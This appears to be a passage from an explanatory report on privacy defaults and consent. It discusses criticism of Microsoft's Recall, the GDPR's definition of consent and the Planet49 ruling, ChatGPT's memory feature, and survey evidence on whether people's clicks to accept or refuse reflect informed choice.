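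Recall's critics objected mainly to the existence of such a complete record, which a thief or an abusive partner might open. They did not object to a company taking their data, since the pictures were never meant to leave the computer. Signal's response also concerned other people, because someone who sends a disappearing message cannot control the recipient's Recall settings.

The episode shows that public criticism can change a default, which affects far more people than individual refusals do. Most of the criticism came before anyone could buy a computer with Recall, so the episode is not evidence of how many buyers would have turned it off. OpenAI's similar feature for recording activity on a Mac, released after this dispute, is off by default.

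### What counts as consent in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes. People must give it by a statement or a clear action, so silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2019, in a case about the online lottery company Planet49, that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent to cookies. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

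By this standard, leaving ChatGPT's memory on is not consent. OpenAI may still be acting lawfully, because companies can also use personal data on other grounds, such as needing it to provide a service the person has signed up for. The rules are stricter for the protected categories, such as health, where a consumer service will often need explicit consent. The 7% of entries in Dash and colleagues' audit that fall into these categories are therefore more legally significant than the 96% that ChatGPT saved without being asked.

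An active choice may still not be meaningful consent. Someone who presses "accept" because they cannot find "refuse" has not chosen freely, and a single switch for memory does not let people agree separately to storing their diet and their diagnosis. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), 43% of respondents knew none of the listed facts about AI chats, such as that a company's employees may be able to read them. People who feel resigned or have strong privacy concerns also press "accept", so the click does not show that they think the exchange is fair.

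Refusals can be uninformed too. Baviskar and colleagues found that some people thought Apple's prompt was about their location. Behaviour is better evidence of what people want when researchers randomly vary the question, because they can then see how many answers depend on the design. It is also better evidence when people go out of their way to change a setting. For example, the 46% of American adult iPhone traffic that came from devices blocking all tracking requests is better evidence than the 74% of traffic that advertisers could track when the default allowed it.

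The design that Farronato and colleagues found best for consumers accepts cookies when people make no choice, which would not count as valid consent under the EU's GDPR. In their model, an unanswered banner counts as a success if the default matches what the person would probably have chosen. The GDPR requires asking people even when a guess about what they want would be correct.
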